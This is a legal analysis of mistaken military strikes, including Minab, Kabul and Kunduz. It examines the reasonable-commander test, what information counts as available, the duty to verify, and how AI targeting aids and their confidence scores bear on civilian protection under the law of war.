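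The signatories based their judgment of the Minab strike on a few public facts. Easily accessible web pages and commercial satellite images suggested that the building had been a school for a decade. A preliminary military investigation had reportedly found that the United States hit it because of outdated intelligence. The signatories concluded that the strike "likely violates international humanitarian law" and could also be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless. Elsewhere in the letter, they objected that the Pentagon had removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm.

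Geoffrey Corn, Dick Jackson, Chris Jenks and Michael Meier answered later that month in Just Security's *In Response to the Letter by International Law Experts*. Each had served as the US Army's senior adviser on the law of war. They shared the signatories' wish to see American forces obey the law but thought the accusation premature. They objected that the signatories had cited an Iranian Red Crescent claim that attacks had hit 498 schools, although a civil society report cited elsewhere in the letter had verified damage to 44. They also argued that the effects of an attack seldom show whether it was lawful without information about why the attackers chose the target.

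They applied the reasonable-belief view to the school. Mistakes happen in war, and a mistake breaks the law only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances. They wrote that relying on this intelligence was "perhaps" unreasonable, but that the letter gave no reason why the planners or the commander should have distrusted it. They quoted the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, which accepts that people who order long-range attacks will rely on information given to them and cannot be expected to know the target personally. No commander in a large campaign can guarantee that every intelligence assessment is accurate.

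On the possible war crime, they pointed out that recklessness requires someone to have been aware of a serious risk and gone ahead anyway. They asked whether the criminal was supposed to be the commander who ordered the attack, the staff officer who proposed the target, or the analyst who assessed the building. They also doubted that any available criminal statute covered a reckless attack of this kind. But they conceded that a case for recklessness might be viable if an investigation found that someone had ignored alerts about the intelligence.

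The advisers were right that a child's death and an old record do not prove that any particular officer acted unreasonably. In April the public knew very little about what those officers had seen. But asking what reason anyone had to distrust the intelligence assumes that officers could trust it by default, while the duty to verify requires an attacker to take feasible steps to check a target even if nothing about it looks suspicious. The disagreement is over whether commanders must check only when they have reason to doubt the intelligence, or must always have reason to believe it before striking. For a fixed building that staff could examine before the war began, the second standard seems closer to the law. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, Milanovic noted that journalists had been able to identify the school from open sources alone.

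Later reporting has also supplied some of the reasons the advisers found missing. If CNN's sources are right, commanders bypassed database warnings of roughly the kind the advisers had in mind. The analyst's 2019 remarks concerned the site itself but never reached the people who approved the strike, so they are much better evidence about the organisation those people worked for than about their good faith.

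Asking who the criminal would be leads to the same difficulty. Everyone the advisers listed could have acted honestly, and perhaps reasonably, on what colleagues had told them. The organisation as a whole still did not act as a reasonable commander would have, because a commander with all of its information would have had strong reason to stop. The advisers sensibly treat the lack of an obvious culprit as a reason for caution about war crimes, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that the state broke the law.

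### The Kabul drone strike

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how an official inquiry handles a good-faith mistake. American forces were leaving Afghanistan in a hurry. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the airport, and the military expected another attack. A strike team followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was helping the local branch of Islamic State and carrying explosives. The driver worked for an American charity. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children from his family.

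The Pentagon first defended the strike and later called it a tragic mistake. That November, the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported that his review had found execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but no violation of the law of war. Drone footage showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was very easy to miss at the time. He called the strike an honest mistake, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

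If an honest belief is enough to excuse a mistaken strike, the review reached the right result, since nothing suggests that the team doubted it was following a bomber. But if the excuse depends on the target's actual status, the strike breached the rule of distinction whatever the team believed, and the United States owed compensation because it had committed a wrong, not as a gesture of sympathy.

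The strike is hard to judge under the reasonable-belief view. In the team's favour, it had only hours to decide, and waiting could have led to many deaths if the car had held a bomb. But confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already thinks, often makes an honest belief unreasonable. Said's own findings therefore make a complete excuse harder to defend. Some bias is normal under pressure, and even a reasonable commander makes mistakes. Still, a reviewer who finds that a team misread the evidence for hours ought to explain why a reasonable team would have misread it too.

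Breakdowns in communication raise a problem that did not arise in Rendulic's case, where the tribunal had only one general's state of mind to consider. In a drone strike, one person may watch the video, another may hold the intelligence about the car and a third may approve the launch. If a colleague fails to pass something on, the person who approves the launch can be mistaken and still have acted entirely reasonably. An inquiry that looks only at whether each person acted in good faith may then excuse everyone and leave no one accountable for the team's failure.

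It also matters who decides what was reasonable. Military investigators understand the pressures of these decisions better than outsiders, but they work for the organisation whose conduct they are judging. Kumar notes that American inquiries into strikes from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz, Syria, in 2019 concentrated on the rules of engagement and did not investigate the strikes as possible war crimes. After an American strike on a mosque in Syria killed 38 people, UN investigators found that US forces had failed to take all feasible precautions, but the United States did not accept fault.

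Judging strikes one at a time can also hide recurring errors. Khan obtained more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, and Hathaway and Khan found repeated errors in them that someone investigating a single strike would tend to treat as bad luck. They know of no American service member held criminally responsible for these mistakes. They would rather make states correct the systems that keep producing the errors than prosecute more individuals. Their evidence is also relevant to whether a mistake was reasonable, because what an organisation can reasonably believe depends on its past experience. After the embassy bombing, the United States could hardly call an outdated target record unforeseeable.

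### Recommendations whose grounds the user cannot inspect

Rendulic could give reasons. He pointed to the roads, the ships and the weather, and the judges could have examined whether these justified burning a whole province, though they did not do so very closely. An officer who accepts a strike recommendation from an AI targeting aid may have no comparable reasons to give. If asked why he thought a building was a barracks, he might be able to answer only that the software had listed it. He can be honest about this, but his belief is mostly that the software performs well on targets of this kind and that its data are current.

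An officer can have good grounds for such a belief without understanding a model's internal workings, if he knows how it did in realistic tests, which errors it tends to make and what it does not check. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence were, as far as is publicly known, honest but had no basis for their confidence. They would be excused if good faith requires only honesty, but if it requires a reasonable belief, it would also matter what they had been told about the software and whether anyone had asked.

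It also matters why the grounds are hidden. Sometimes nobody can explain why a machine-learning model ranked one building above another. At Minab, however, the main ground for treating the school as military was an old label in a database. Someone could have questioned it by checking the date of the newest image, without any advance in the science of explaining AI. If the software made that label look more reliable than it was, as Orenstein fears, an officer might sincerely feel that the system had checked information it had only repeated.

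Speed makes this worse. Rona notes that in other conflicts analysts reportedly had as little as 20 seconds to judge an AI-generated target. That is enough time to notice an obvious problem but hardly enough to form an independent view, so an analyst's good faith amounts to little more than a lack of suspicion. Rona suspects that without AI the staff at Minab might have paid more attention to what they could physically observe. That is speculation, since people working without AI failed to recognize the embassy in Belgrade, which was also visible. But he is right that people who expect no consequences for accepting a bad recommendation have less reason to question it.

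*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, an article on state responsibility, traces the legal difficulty to older uncertainty about how the law of war treats mistakes, rather than to AI. This is largely true of Minab as well, since lawyers would still disagree without Maven about whether an honest error excuses an attack on a school. AI makes the disagreement matter more because a targeting aid can give a large staff thousands of sincere beliefs that none of them could defend independently. If an honest belief were enough to excuse a strike, a military could reduce its legal exposure by buying software that showed its users less information.

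Hayashi's Lieber Institute article offers a way to close that gap in criminal law. He argues that the International Criminal Court should accept a mistake of fact only if it was reasonable, so that wilful blindness and the reckless use of faulty information would no longer count as excuses. The text of the court's statute makes this argument difficult to use in an actual prosecution. Military inquiries could adopt the standard more easily. An officer who relied on an AI strike recommendation would then have to point to something else that made the recommendation reasonable to believe, such as a recent image or a test of the software on similar targets.

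## Available information and the duty to verify

The reasonable commander test compares a commander's decision with what a reasonable officer would have done with the same information, so whoever applies it has to decide what that information was. At Minab, the people who approved the strike apparently had an old record. An analyst's remarks were in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database, and the school had its own website. An officer who looks reasonable if only the record counts might look careless if the remarks and the website count too.

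Lawyers judge a decision on what they call the available information. They agree that this excludes anything that came to light afterwards, but they disagree about whom it had to be available to.

### Five readings of "available"

The readings below run roughly from narrow to wide, and each adds something to the one above it.

| Reading | Information that counts | What this would include at Minab |
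|---|---|---|
| Seen | What the decision-maker had read or heard | The old record and the rest of the target folder |
| On request | What the staff would have supplied if asked | Probably the age of the newest image, and a newer image |
| Whole force | What the armed force held anywhere | The analyst's remarks from 2019 |
| Public | What anyone could look up | The school's website, business listings, commercial satellite images |
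| Tool | What a tool already in use could have found | A mismatch between old and new images |

The "seen" reading is easy to apply and fair to the individual, which makes it attractive when someone faces prison. But it protects an officer who asks no questions, and it protects him more when his staff tell him less.

The "on request" reading is closer to how a headquarters works, because a general learns almost everything from other people and part of his job is to ask them questions. It helps little, though, when the staff would have given an honest but wrong answer. Central Command's targeting staff, for example, would probably have said no if asked whether anybody had ever doubted the Minab record.

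Under the "whole force" reading, an armed force cannot improve its legal position by storing information badly. That seems right for a state, which can pay compensation based on what its offices collectively knew. The reading is much harsher on a commander, who would be held responsible for missing a note he had no means of finding.

Public information raises a different worry, since an enemy can put up a false website. But even an unreliable website can give planners a reason to check, for example by ordering a new photograph of a building, and that is its main use.

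The "tool" reading is the newest and the easiest to abuse, because after any mistake a critic can think of a query that would have exposed it. The reading needs a limit. Perhaps it should apply only if the users knew the tool could run the check and could have run it on every target of that kind. A comparison of old and new images of fixed buildings might pass this test, but a question that someone thought of only after the strike would not.

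### What states have declared

When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I on 28 January 1998, it attached statements on how it understood the treaty. The government told Parliament that most of them resembled statements it had made on signing in 1977 (Hansard, 1998). According to one of the 1998 statements, reproduced in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks have to act on their assessment of "information from all sources which is reasonably available to them at the relevant time".

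Parts of this formula favour a wide reading. Nothing restricts "all sources" to military files, so a school's website could count. "Reasonably" suggests that a commander cannot plead ignorance of something a modest effort would have uncovered. But the information must have been available "to them", meaning the people responsible for the attack, and not just to their armed force. The British wording therefore best fits the "on request" reading, extended to include some public information. It would cover the 2019 remarks only if a reasonable planner could have found them, which seems doubtful.

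The British text does not make clear whether "them" means each person separately or all of them together. If a planner knows that a building is a clinic and the commander does not, the information is available to one of the people responsible, but the text does not settle whether that is enough.

Verdragenbank's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows slight differences in the wording other governments chose. Ireland and New Zealand followed the British formula. Australia, Italy and the Netherlands kept "all sources" but left out "reasonably". Without that word, commanders might not have to look beyond the information they already have, or they might have to consider everything available. Canada kept "reasonably", left out "all sources", and added that nobody may judge a decision on information that emerged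 later.

Austria came closest to the "seen" reading, declaring that the information "actually available" at the time is decisive. This still does not quite mean "actually seen", since an image on an officer's own screen is available to him even if he has not opened it. Germany would judge the person responsible on all the information available to him, without hindsight.

Belgium's wording is the most useful when information is divided. Under it, a commander can base a decision only on relevant information that was available and "that it has been feasible for him to obtain". Spain made a similar declaration. On this approach, deciding what information was available also requires asking what the commander should have tried to get, which is the subject of the duty to verify.

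The declarations all reject judging decisions in hindsight, but none expressly addresses information held on another office's computer, and one state's understanding of a treaty does not bind the others. Rejecting hindsight gives limited help to the attackers at Minab, because the analyst's remarks and the public traces of the school existed before the strike. Whether planners could reasonably have obtained this information is a separate question from whether anyone discovered it too late.

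The United States made its position clearer in July 2023, when the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published by the American Society of International Law, quotes the main changes. The Pentagon's lawyers define available information as information relevant to whether the target is a military objective, such as the use of a building or assessments of civilian presence, but they do not specify who must have held it.

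In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary on the changes, retired Royal Air Force lawyer Bill Boothby points out that the manual still does not put "reasonably" before "available". In his view, the law requires an attacker to consider all relevant and reasonably available information. He also distinguishes considering information from relying on it. The manual allows people to rely on information they gathered themselves or got from others, but Boothby thinks they should first consider everything relevant and reasonably available, then rely on whatever proves most trustworthy. On this view, an officer who relies on a database record because he opened nothing else has failed to consider whatever other relevant information was reasonably available.

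The omission may matter less than Boothby fears, because the manual refers to reasonableness elsewhere. It treats "the time and resources reasonably available" as relevant to how carefully a commander must assess a target. It also lists precautions that go well beyond considering what the commander has already seen, such as reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals.

### Who must verify, and what is feasible

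Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides on one must do "everything feasible" to check that its targets are military and not civilian. Many lawyers regard the rule as customary law, which would make it binding on the United States too.

This duty falls on planners as well as commanders, not only on whoever gives the final approval. It is harder to say whether the duty covers someone who maintains the target database, since that person may never learn of any particular attack. But Article 57 also imposes a wider obligation to take constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct his forces to use their available technical means to identify targets properly (quoted in Wolf, 2025, *Applying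 Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*).

If that is right, a commander cannot always defend himself by saying that a fact never reached him, because he may have had a duty to build the channel that would have delivered it. The lack of a link between the analyst's tool and the database at Minab would then be part of the alleged failure rather than an excuse for it. This argument is stronger against the people who ran the system for years than against an officer who arrived a month before the war.

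States have largely agreed on what "feasible" means. Britain, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain all declared that it means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. The Pentagon uses the same definition, but it refers to "feasible precautions". Critics in Congress wanted "all feasible precautions" and argued that leaving out "all" dangerously lowers the standard.

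Wolf turns the definition into a comparison in which a precaution is feasible when the civilian harm it would prevent outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, danger to the attacker's troops, or the chance that a real target gets away. He adds that this comparison judges whether a particular check is worth making and is separate from the proportionality test.

The duty to verify is unusual among the rules of war because it depends on comparing the burden of a check with its benefit. A state can lawfully skip a check that is too burdensome, but it cannot justify deliberately attacking civilians on the grounds that sparing them would be too burdensome. Whether a check is required therefore depends heavily on who estimates the burden. An attacker in a hurry will tend to overestimate the burden of waiting, and the civilians who would benefit have no say.

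Long-range attacks also make the rule harder to apply. The officers who launched the missiles at Minab could not look at the building. The ICRC's commentary, which the four former Army advisers cited in defence of the planners, lets commanders in such cases rely on intelligence from others. But Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher writing for Völkerrechtsblog, cites the same paragraph to argue that a commander must still assess how reliable that information is. Taken together, these points mean that a commander need not visit the target, but someone under his authority has to test what he is told about it.

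A reasonable test for the barracks inside a walled compound might be short. A planner could ask when someone last photographed the building, compare that photograph with the record, and order a new photograph if the last one was old. The Pentagon's examples of precautions include gathering more information through surveillance and checking locations against lists of protected sites. Checking the lists would probably have failed at Minab, because the target list and the no-strike list shared a database.

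Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, thinks that Iran clearly breached its own obligation to protect its civilians by putting a school so close to a military compound. He still lists questions for the American inquiry about the attackers' own work, including which sources of relevant information they did not consider and why. Iran's breach would not have made it any less feasible for the attackers to check those sources.

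### Verification by stages

An AI targeting aid spreads verification over more decisions, many of which people take long before anyone approves a strike. Wolf divides the process into stages and argues that the duty covers all of them:

1. Lawyers and commanders decide what kind of person or object is a lawful target, such as members of a certain armed group.
2. Someone chooses a method for sorting people or objects into targets and non-targets: soldiers on the spot, analysts with files, or software with human review.
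3. Someone chooses the features by which to recognise a target.
4. The software applies those features, and a person accepts or rejects the result.
5. If nobody yet knows where the target is, the attackers identify and locate it, again by some method and some set of features.

He includes every stage because carelessness in one can undo care in another. He imagines a force that studies a factory thoroughly and correctly concludes that it is a military objective. To protect its pilots, the force then orders them to bomb from so high that they cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones nearby. If the duty ended once the force had classified the factory, the pilots could lawfully bomb without being able to identify it.

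Attackers mostly recognise targets by proxies. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to an army, and his uniform is evidence of that. Where fighters wear no uniform, software may combine many weak signs. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender used signs such as frequent changes of phone or address, and that the human operator mainly checked whether the person was male. Israel disputes parts of this account, and Wolf uses it only as an illustration. If the account is accurate, the human check could catch the error when the software mistook a woman for a fighter, but not when it mistook a male civilian for one.

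Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often the chosen features wrongly identify civilians as targets. Without that rate, no one can judge whether a further check is worth the time it takes. A check that halves the errors in 1,000 strike recommendations prevents 100 mistaken targets if one in five recommendations is wrong, but only five if one in 100 is wrong. The check takes the same time in both cases, so it may be feasible in the first and not in the second. How sure an attacker must be about any one target is a separate question.

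Wolf concentrates on groups of people, but his scheme also applies to old buildings. At Minab the proxy was a label in a database. Such a label is good evidence of a building's use in the year it was photographed, but becomes less reliable over time. Staff needed a test to know how much less reliable, and a simple one was possible. They could have drawn a sample of old Iranian records, compared them with recent images, and counted how many were wrong. An error rate of even a few percent would have been a strong reason to re-examine every old record on the first day's list. There is no public sign that anyone ran such a test.

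Wolf sees no inherent reason for a software aid to make more false identifications than a human analyst. If testing shows that it makes fewer, the duty to verify might favour using it. A force that had a good image-comparison tool but left it switched off would then find that choice hard to defend. This is the most persuasive argument for the "tool" reading.

### Verifying the tool

Gbele argues on two legal grounds that attackers must verify the software they rely on as well as the target. The first treats the software as part of verification, so checking it is part of doing everything feasible to verify the target. The second treats it as part of the means and methods of an attack, which Article 57 requires attackers to choose with all feasible precautions. On either ground, she thinks having a person present does not alone satisfy a commander's duty if opaque or poorly tested software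 has filtered what that person sees.

Verifying a tool includes learning what it does not check, so her argument does not depend on Maven having misidentified the school. Testing Maven with a few deliberately outdated records would have shown whether it flagged them to users, and could have corrected the Central Command staff who believed it did.

A commander cannot audit software before every strike. It is sensible for a force to test the software when adopting it, and again whenever the supplier changes the model or the force puts it to a new use. The duty to verify then falls partly on people far from any particular attack, as it does with the target database. The commander has the smaller duty of knowing what the tests covered and noticing when he is using the software outside the conditions tested.

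The Pentagon had described training and "red-teaming" (having colleagues attack a plan's assumptions) against cognitive bias as policy that goes beyond the law. In his commentary on the manual, Boothby disagrees. If a force knows that bias leads to misidentified targets, and knows of processes that reduce it, he thinks those processes are feasible precautions and therefore compulsory. The same reasoning would apply to a known software weakness with a known remedy. It would not cover undiscovered weaknesses, although a force that never tests its tools will leave most of their weaknesses undiscovered.

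Companies hold some of the relevant knowledge. In another post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, Kobi Leins and Helen Durham ask who is responsible for the accuracy of commercial satellite data and whether commanders can be expected to question it. They note that the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new ways of gathering information. This benefits civilians near a target, since a recent picture of almost any building is now easy to get. But a commander may also have plenty of information whose quality only a supplier can judge.

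### Time pressure of one's own making

A commander under fire has little time to verify information. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the law does not prevent people from "acting at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflicts. Boothby agrees that troops' need for an immediate response is a good example of a military consideration that limits what is practicable. He adds that hypersonic weapons and cyberattacks may leave even less time.

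The circumstances at Minab were very different. The strike came on the first day of a war the United States had chosen to begin, after what Boothby calls a protracted build-up. He thinks this gave planners every incentive and opportunity to select the first day's targets with the greatest care. The building could not move, and as far as anyone has reported, no American was in danger from it that morning.

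The force could reply that the pace had a military purpose, since each target that planners postponed might have had time to empty or to fire. That risk counts under Wolf's comparison, and the law does not require anyone to fight slowly, but the risk varies from target to target. A missile launcher that may fire within the hour has to be hit quickly or not at all. For a building in a naval compound, planners would have to explain what they would have lost by waiting a day for a new photograph. They might have a good answer, such as the surprise of striking the whole base at once, but a general appeal to the campaign's tempo would not be enough.

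Whether a check counts as feasible depends partly on when feasibility is judged. States assess it in "all circumstances ruling at the time", and if that means the last hour before launch, almost any check can look impossible. But Article 57 binds those who plan an attack, and they had weeks. They could feasibly have started with fewer targets or left the buildings with old records until last. A force should therefore be able to plead lack of time much less readily when its own earlier choices caused the shortage than when the enemy or the situation did.

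Lawyers measure reasonable conduct partly against what commanders normally do. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn that if AI makes a very high tempo normal, this standard may gradually drift until skipping checks seems reasonable simply because everyone does it. Reports of the number of targets struck in Iran in the first four days range from nearly 2,000 (Gbele) to roughly 5,000 (Woodcock and Dorsey). Even the lower figure averages about one target every three minutes. Woodcock and Dorsey also cite a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

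They argue that friction in the targeting process, which engineers tend to remove as waste, gives people time to doubt and check. This is partly true, but some friction is only retyping, such as copying coordinates by hand, and makes nobody safer. A better version of their argument is that a force that removes a slow step should find out whether anyone was using it to catch mistakes.

Their prediction about legal standards is hard to confirm, since no court has yet excused a strike because AI made it fast. Krass's reply deserves some weight, because a rule that ignored speed would lose the respect of the people it is meant to guide. But her phrase was "the speed of relevance", and speed is relevant only when delay would have a downside. If a force buys software to go faster and then says it was moving too fast to check, its argument is circular.

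Analysts could also use the time that AI saves to check targets. At ten minutes per target, 21 trained analysts could compare 1,000 fixed targets with recent images in one eight-hour shift. Some images would raise questions that take much longer to answer. Still, faster preparation seems unlikely to make verification less feasible unless commanders use all the time saved to prepare more targets.

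The pace of February 2026 did not cause the record-keeping failures. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said analysts warned their seniors that records had gone years without review, and the leadership considered that level of maintenance acceptable. He is one witness, and he may have reasons to blame the leadership. If he is right, the agency failed to meet a schedule it had itself considered practicable, which makes it hard to argue that regular reviews were not feasible.

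Staff shortages raise a similar problem. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes Hegseth's cuts to the civilian-harm teams as part of a deliberate weakening of the protections meant to ensure compliance with the law. A poor army that never had such teams does not break the law by lacking them, but a rich army that cut its teams is less convincing when it says it had nobody to do the checking. The officers who worked with what remained have a better excuse than the people who made the cuts.

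### The Kunduz hospital

The American attack on the Kunduz hospital shows that people can easily fail to connect two pieces of information even when doing so would take little effort. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had sent its coordinates to American and Afghan officials several days before the attack, and the hospital was on the American no-strike list.

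Most of what is known about these events comes from US Central Command's investigation and the generals' briefings on it. On the night of 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship took off early because of a report that troops were under fire. The crew left without a normal briefing or the no-strike list. In flight, the aircraft's electronic link failed, so the crew could not send video or messages. They believed someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved farther from the city, which made their targeting system less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the intended target, a compound that insurgents were thought to hold, the system pointed to an open field.

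The crew looked for a large building nearby that matched the description they had from the ground, and chose the hospital, about 400 metres from the real target. When they returned to their original orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but they trusted the description over the coordinates. The American commander on the ground could not see either building.

About a minute before firing, the crew radioed their headquarters at Bagram and read out the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. The coordinates matched the hospital's on the no-strike list. Headquarters had access to the list, but nobody there noticed the match. The gunship fired for about half an hour, killing 42 people.

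In Wolf's terms, this was a failure to identify the target, whereas Minab was a failure to classify it. The force had chosen a compound it believed it could lawfully attack, and the crew hit a different one. It is also clearer here than at Minab whether the information was available under each of the five readings. On the "seen" reading, it was not available to the crew, because they did not have the list. But headquarters could have supplied the answer on request, and the crew's radio call was almost such a request. The "whole force" reading is unnecessary, because the coordinates and the list were in the same headquarters at the same moment. A simple non-AI program that compared any coordinates with the list would have raised an alarm.

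Time pressure was more genuine than at Minab, since headquarters believed that troops on the ground needed immediate protection. That may excuse the hurried take-off, but it does little to explain why headquarters did not check the coordinates from the radio call against the list. The check would have taken very little time, and headquarters had no other way to catch the mistake.

The duty continued after the firing began. According to the ICRC's online casebook, attackers must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is prohibited. About twelve minutes into the attack, MSF telephoned an officer at Bagram and told him that the hospital was under fire. The crew had stopped firing by the time headquarters understood what was happening. France has declared that the duty to cancel depends on the information available to the person deciding. On that view, the officers at Bagram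 had reason to stop the attack from the moment of the call, but the crew had none.

Central Command disciplined sixteen people, including a general, with measures ranging from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command. The investigators had found a chain of human errors, failed equipment and tired people, and did not need to choose one culprit before acting. Discipline has an advantage when information is divided, because each person can answer for his own mistake. Its weakness here, as after the Kabul strike, was that the military judged itself. MSF called the penalties out of proportion to the deaths and asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which Additional Protocol I created for such cases. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, and neither gave it.

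## Doubt, and what a machine's confidence score is worth

A force can make every feasible check and still be unsure about a target. The law of war gives civilians the benefit of whatever doubt remains, but lawyers disagree about how much doubt it takes to rule out an attack. AI targeting aids can express doubt as a number, but a score of 90 percent may not measure the kind of doubt that matters legally, even though it appears to.

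### The presumption of civilian status

Additional Protocol I has two rules for cases of doubt, which lawyers together call the presumption of civilian status. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

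Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, read both rules narrowly in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023). They point out that Article 52(3) does not protect things like communication facilities, which often serve both civilians and soldiers. They also think the drafters chose "considered" over "presumed" for people because they wanted a rule soldiers could apply without thinking like lawyers. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) cite a commentary by three participants in the negotiations, who wrote that the choice of word did not change the meaning.

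Both rules begin "in case of doubt", which makes them awkward to apply when information is divided, because the person who has the doubt may not be the person who decides. At Minab the analyst apparently had doubts in 2019, but the people who approved the strike apparently had none about this building. The treaty lists a school as one of its examples, but planners who believe a building is a barracks have no doubt to resolve.

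The presumption could still have protected the school if the database warnings about outdated Iranian records counted as doubt. There is a good argument that they should, since a warning that a record may be wrong is a reason to doubt it. But commanders can easily disregard a warning that covers much of a target list, so the duty to verify protects civilians better here because it applies whether or not commanders suspect an error.

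### The American change of 2023

From 2015, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued mainly that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and that enemies would exploit it by hiding among civilians. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023. The official announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual's examples include a civilian school. This still appears to be the current text.

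As written, the American rule is broader than the treaty's because it is the starting point for every target, not only doubtful ones. Nasu and Watts fear that it will make soldiers hesitate and expose them to accusations of unlawful killing. Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* objects that the Pentagon turned a cautious practice into law, although the Army's field manual had called that practice "more restrictive" than the law required.

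The same passage of the manual lets people attack despite "some doubt" if they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to reduce the risk to civilians. They need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof, though it rules out mere speculation.

In Articles of War's *What's In a Presumption?*, Geoffrey Corn, one of the four former Army advisers who later objected to the open letter about Minab, identified a weakness in the manual's presumption of civilian status. The strength of a presumption depends on the evidence needed to overcome it. Telling jurors that a defendant is presumed innocent means little until they know how strong the proof of guilt must be. If an honest belief is enough to overcome the presumption of civilian status, that standard removes much of the protection the presumption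 provides. Corn wondered whether the drafters meant "reasonable" when they wrote "good faith", since they could have used that word instead.

His objection applies to old records. The database label at Minab did "indicate" that the building was military, so on a literal reading of the manual, the label overcame the presumption before anyone opened a recent photograph. Only the separate duty to take feasible precautions would have required someone to open one.

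### How much doubt is too much

Hardly any lawyer thinks that the slightest doubt forbids an attack. Schmitt and Schauss found in the records of the conference that drafted the Protocol in the 1970s that the delegates did not settle how much doubt is enough. States and scholars have since proposed several levels, including one each from the American law professors Corn and Adil Haque in 2012.

| Who proposed or used it | How sure an attacker must be |
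|---|---|
| British military manual | Sure enough that no "substantial doubt" remains, with allowance for the safety of troops |
| American forces in Iraq | "Reasonable certainty", which they called positive identification |
| American policy from 2013 for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields | "Near certainty", both about the target and that no civilians will be hurt |
| Harvard manual on air and missile warfare | Sure enough that a reasonable attacker would not hold back |
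| Corn | Reasonable suspicion for ordinary military targets, probable cause for civilian-type objects, more likely than not for civilians who have joined the fighting |
| Haque | At least a reasonable belief, and more when a mistake would be worse |

The 2013 standard was a policy, and the government could relax it without changing its view of the law.

Schmitt and Schauss argue that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the circumstances, with no single fixed threshold. Michael Schmitt restated their approach in Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023). The more valuable a target would be if correctly identified, the more uncertainty the attacker may accept. The attacker should discount that value for the chance that the identification is wrong, the weapon will fail to do the damage, or the damage will not have the desired effect. The attacker then weighs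 the discounted value against the harm of a mistake, which can be much greater for a building because it may be full of people.

Sensible people behave this way. Soldiers will fire at a probable missile launcher on weaker evidence than they would want for a probable warehouse. The same reasoning does little to justify the decision of the planners at Minab, since a building beside a naval base was presumably a less valuable target than a launcher, and a mistake about it could kill many people.

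Attackers estimate a target's value themselves, so if they rate it highly enough, the sliding scale could permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. The only minimum Schmitt and Schauss identify is that the evidence must be more than speculation.

Haque's test answers readings this permissive, though he published it seven years before Schmitt and Schauss wrote. He sets a minimum standard of evidence that no military value can lower. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not, and it must be weighty or reliable enough to justify any belief at all. Otherwise the attacker should suspend judgement. The stakes matter only once the evidence meets this standard. A reasonable belief might then justify attacking an insurgent leader when waiting is not feasible, but attacking a member of the group who does minor office work might require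 near certainty.

Haque wrote about people, but his test extends easily to buildings, and its requirement that evidence have enough weight is especially useful for judging software. One old report can strongly suggest that a building is military and still be too thin to act on. A percentage alone doesn't show whether the evidence behind it is thin or solid.

Modirzadeh (2025) describes a school of thought among military lawyers preparing for large-scale war. They accept the law but want to interpret it more loosely, because they think stricter readings would put unsustainable limits on commanders fighting fast in a possibly existential war. If they prevail, forces will tolerate more doubt about each target while software gives them more targets.

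### Why most of a 90 percent tool's targets can be wrong

A confidence score is a number that a program attaches to an output to express how likely that output is to be right. Engineers call the scores calibrated if, for example, outputs marked 90 percent are right nine times in ten. Scores calibrated in one setting can be badly off in another. The calculations from here to the end of the part on 1,000 strikes use numbers invented for illustration.

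Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 buildings in a town are military, and that a tool classifies 90 percent of military buildings and 90 percent of civilian buildings correctly. It flags 45 military buildings and 95 of the 950 civilian ones. Only 32 percent of the 140 flagged buildings are therefore military. About two in three of the tool's strike recommendations are wrong, even though it performs as well as its supplier promised.

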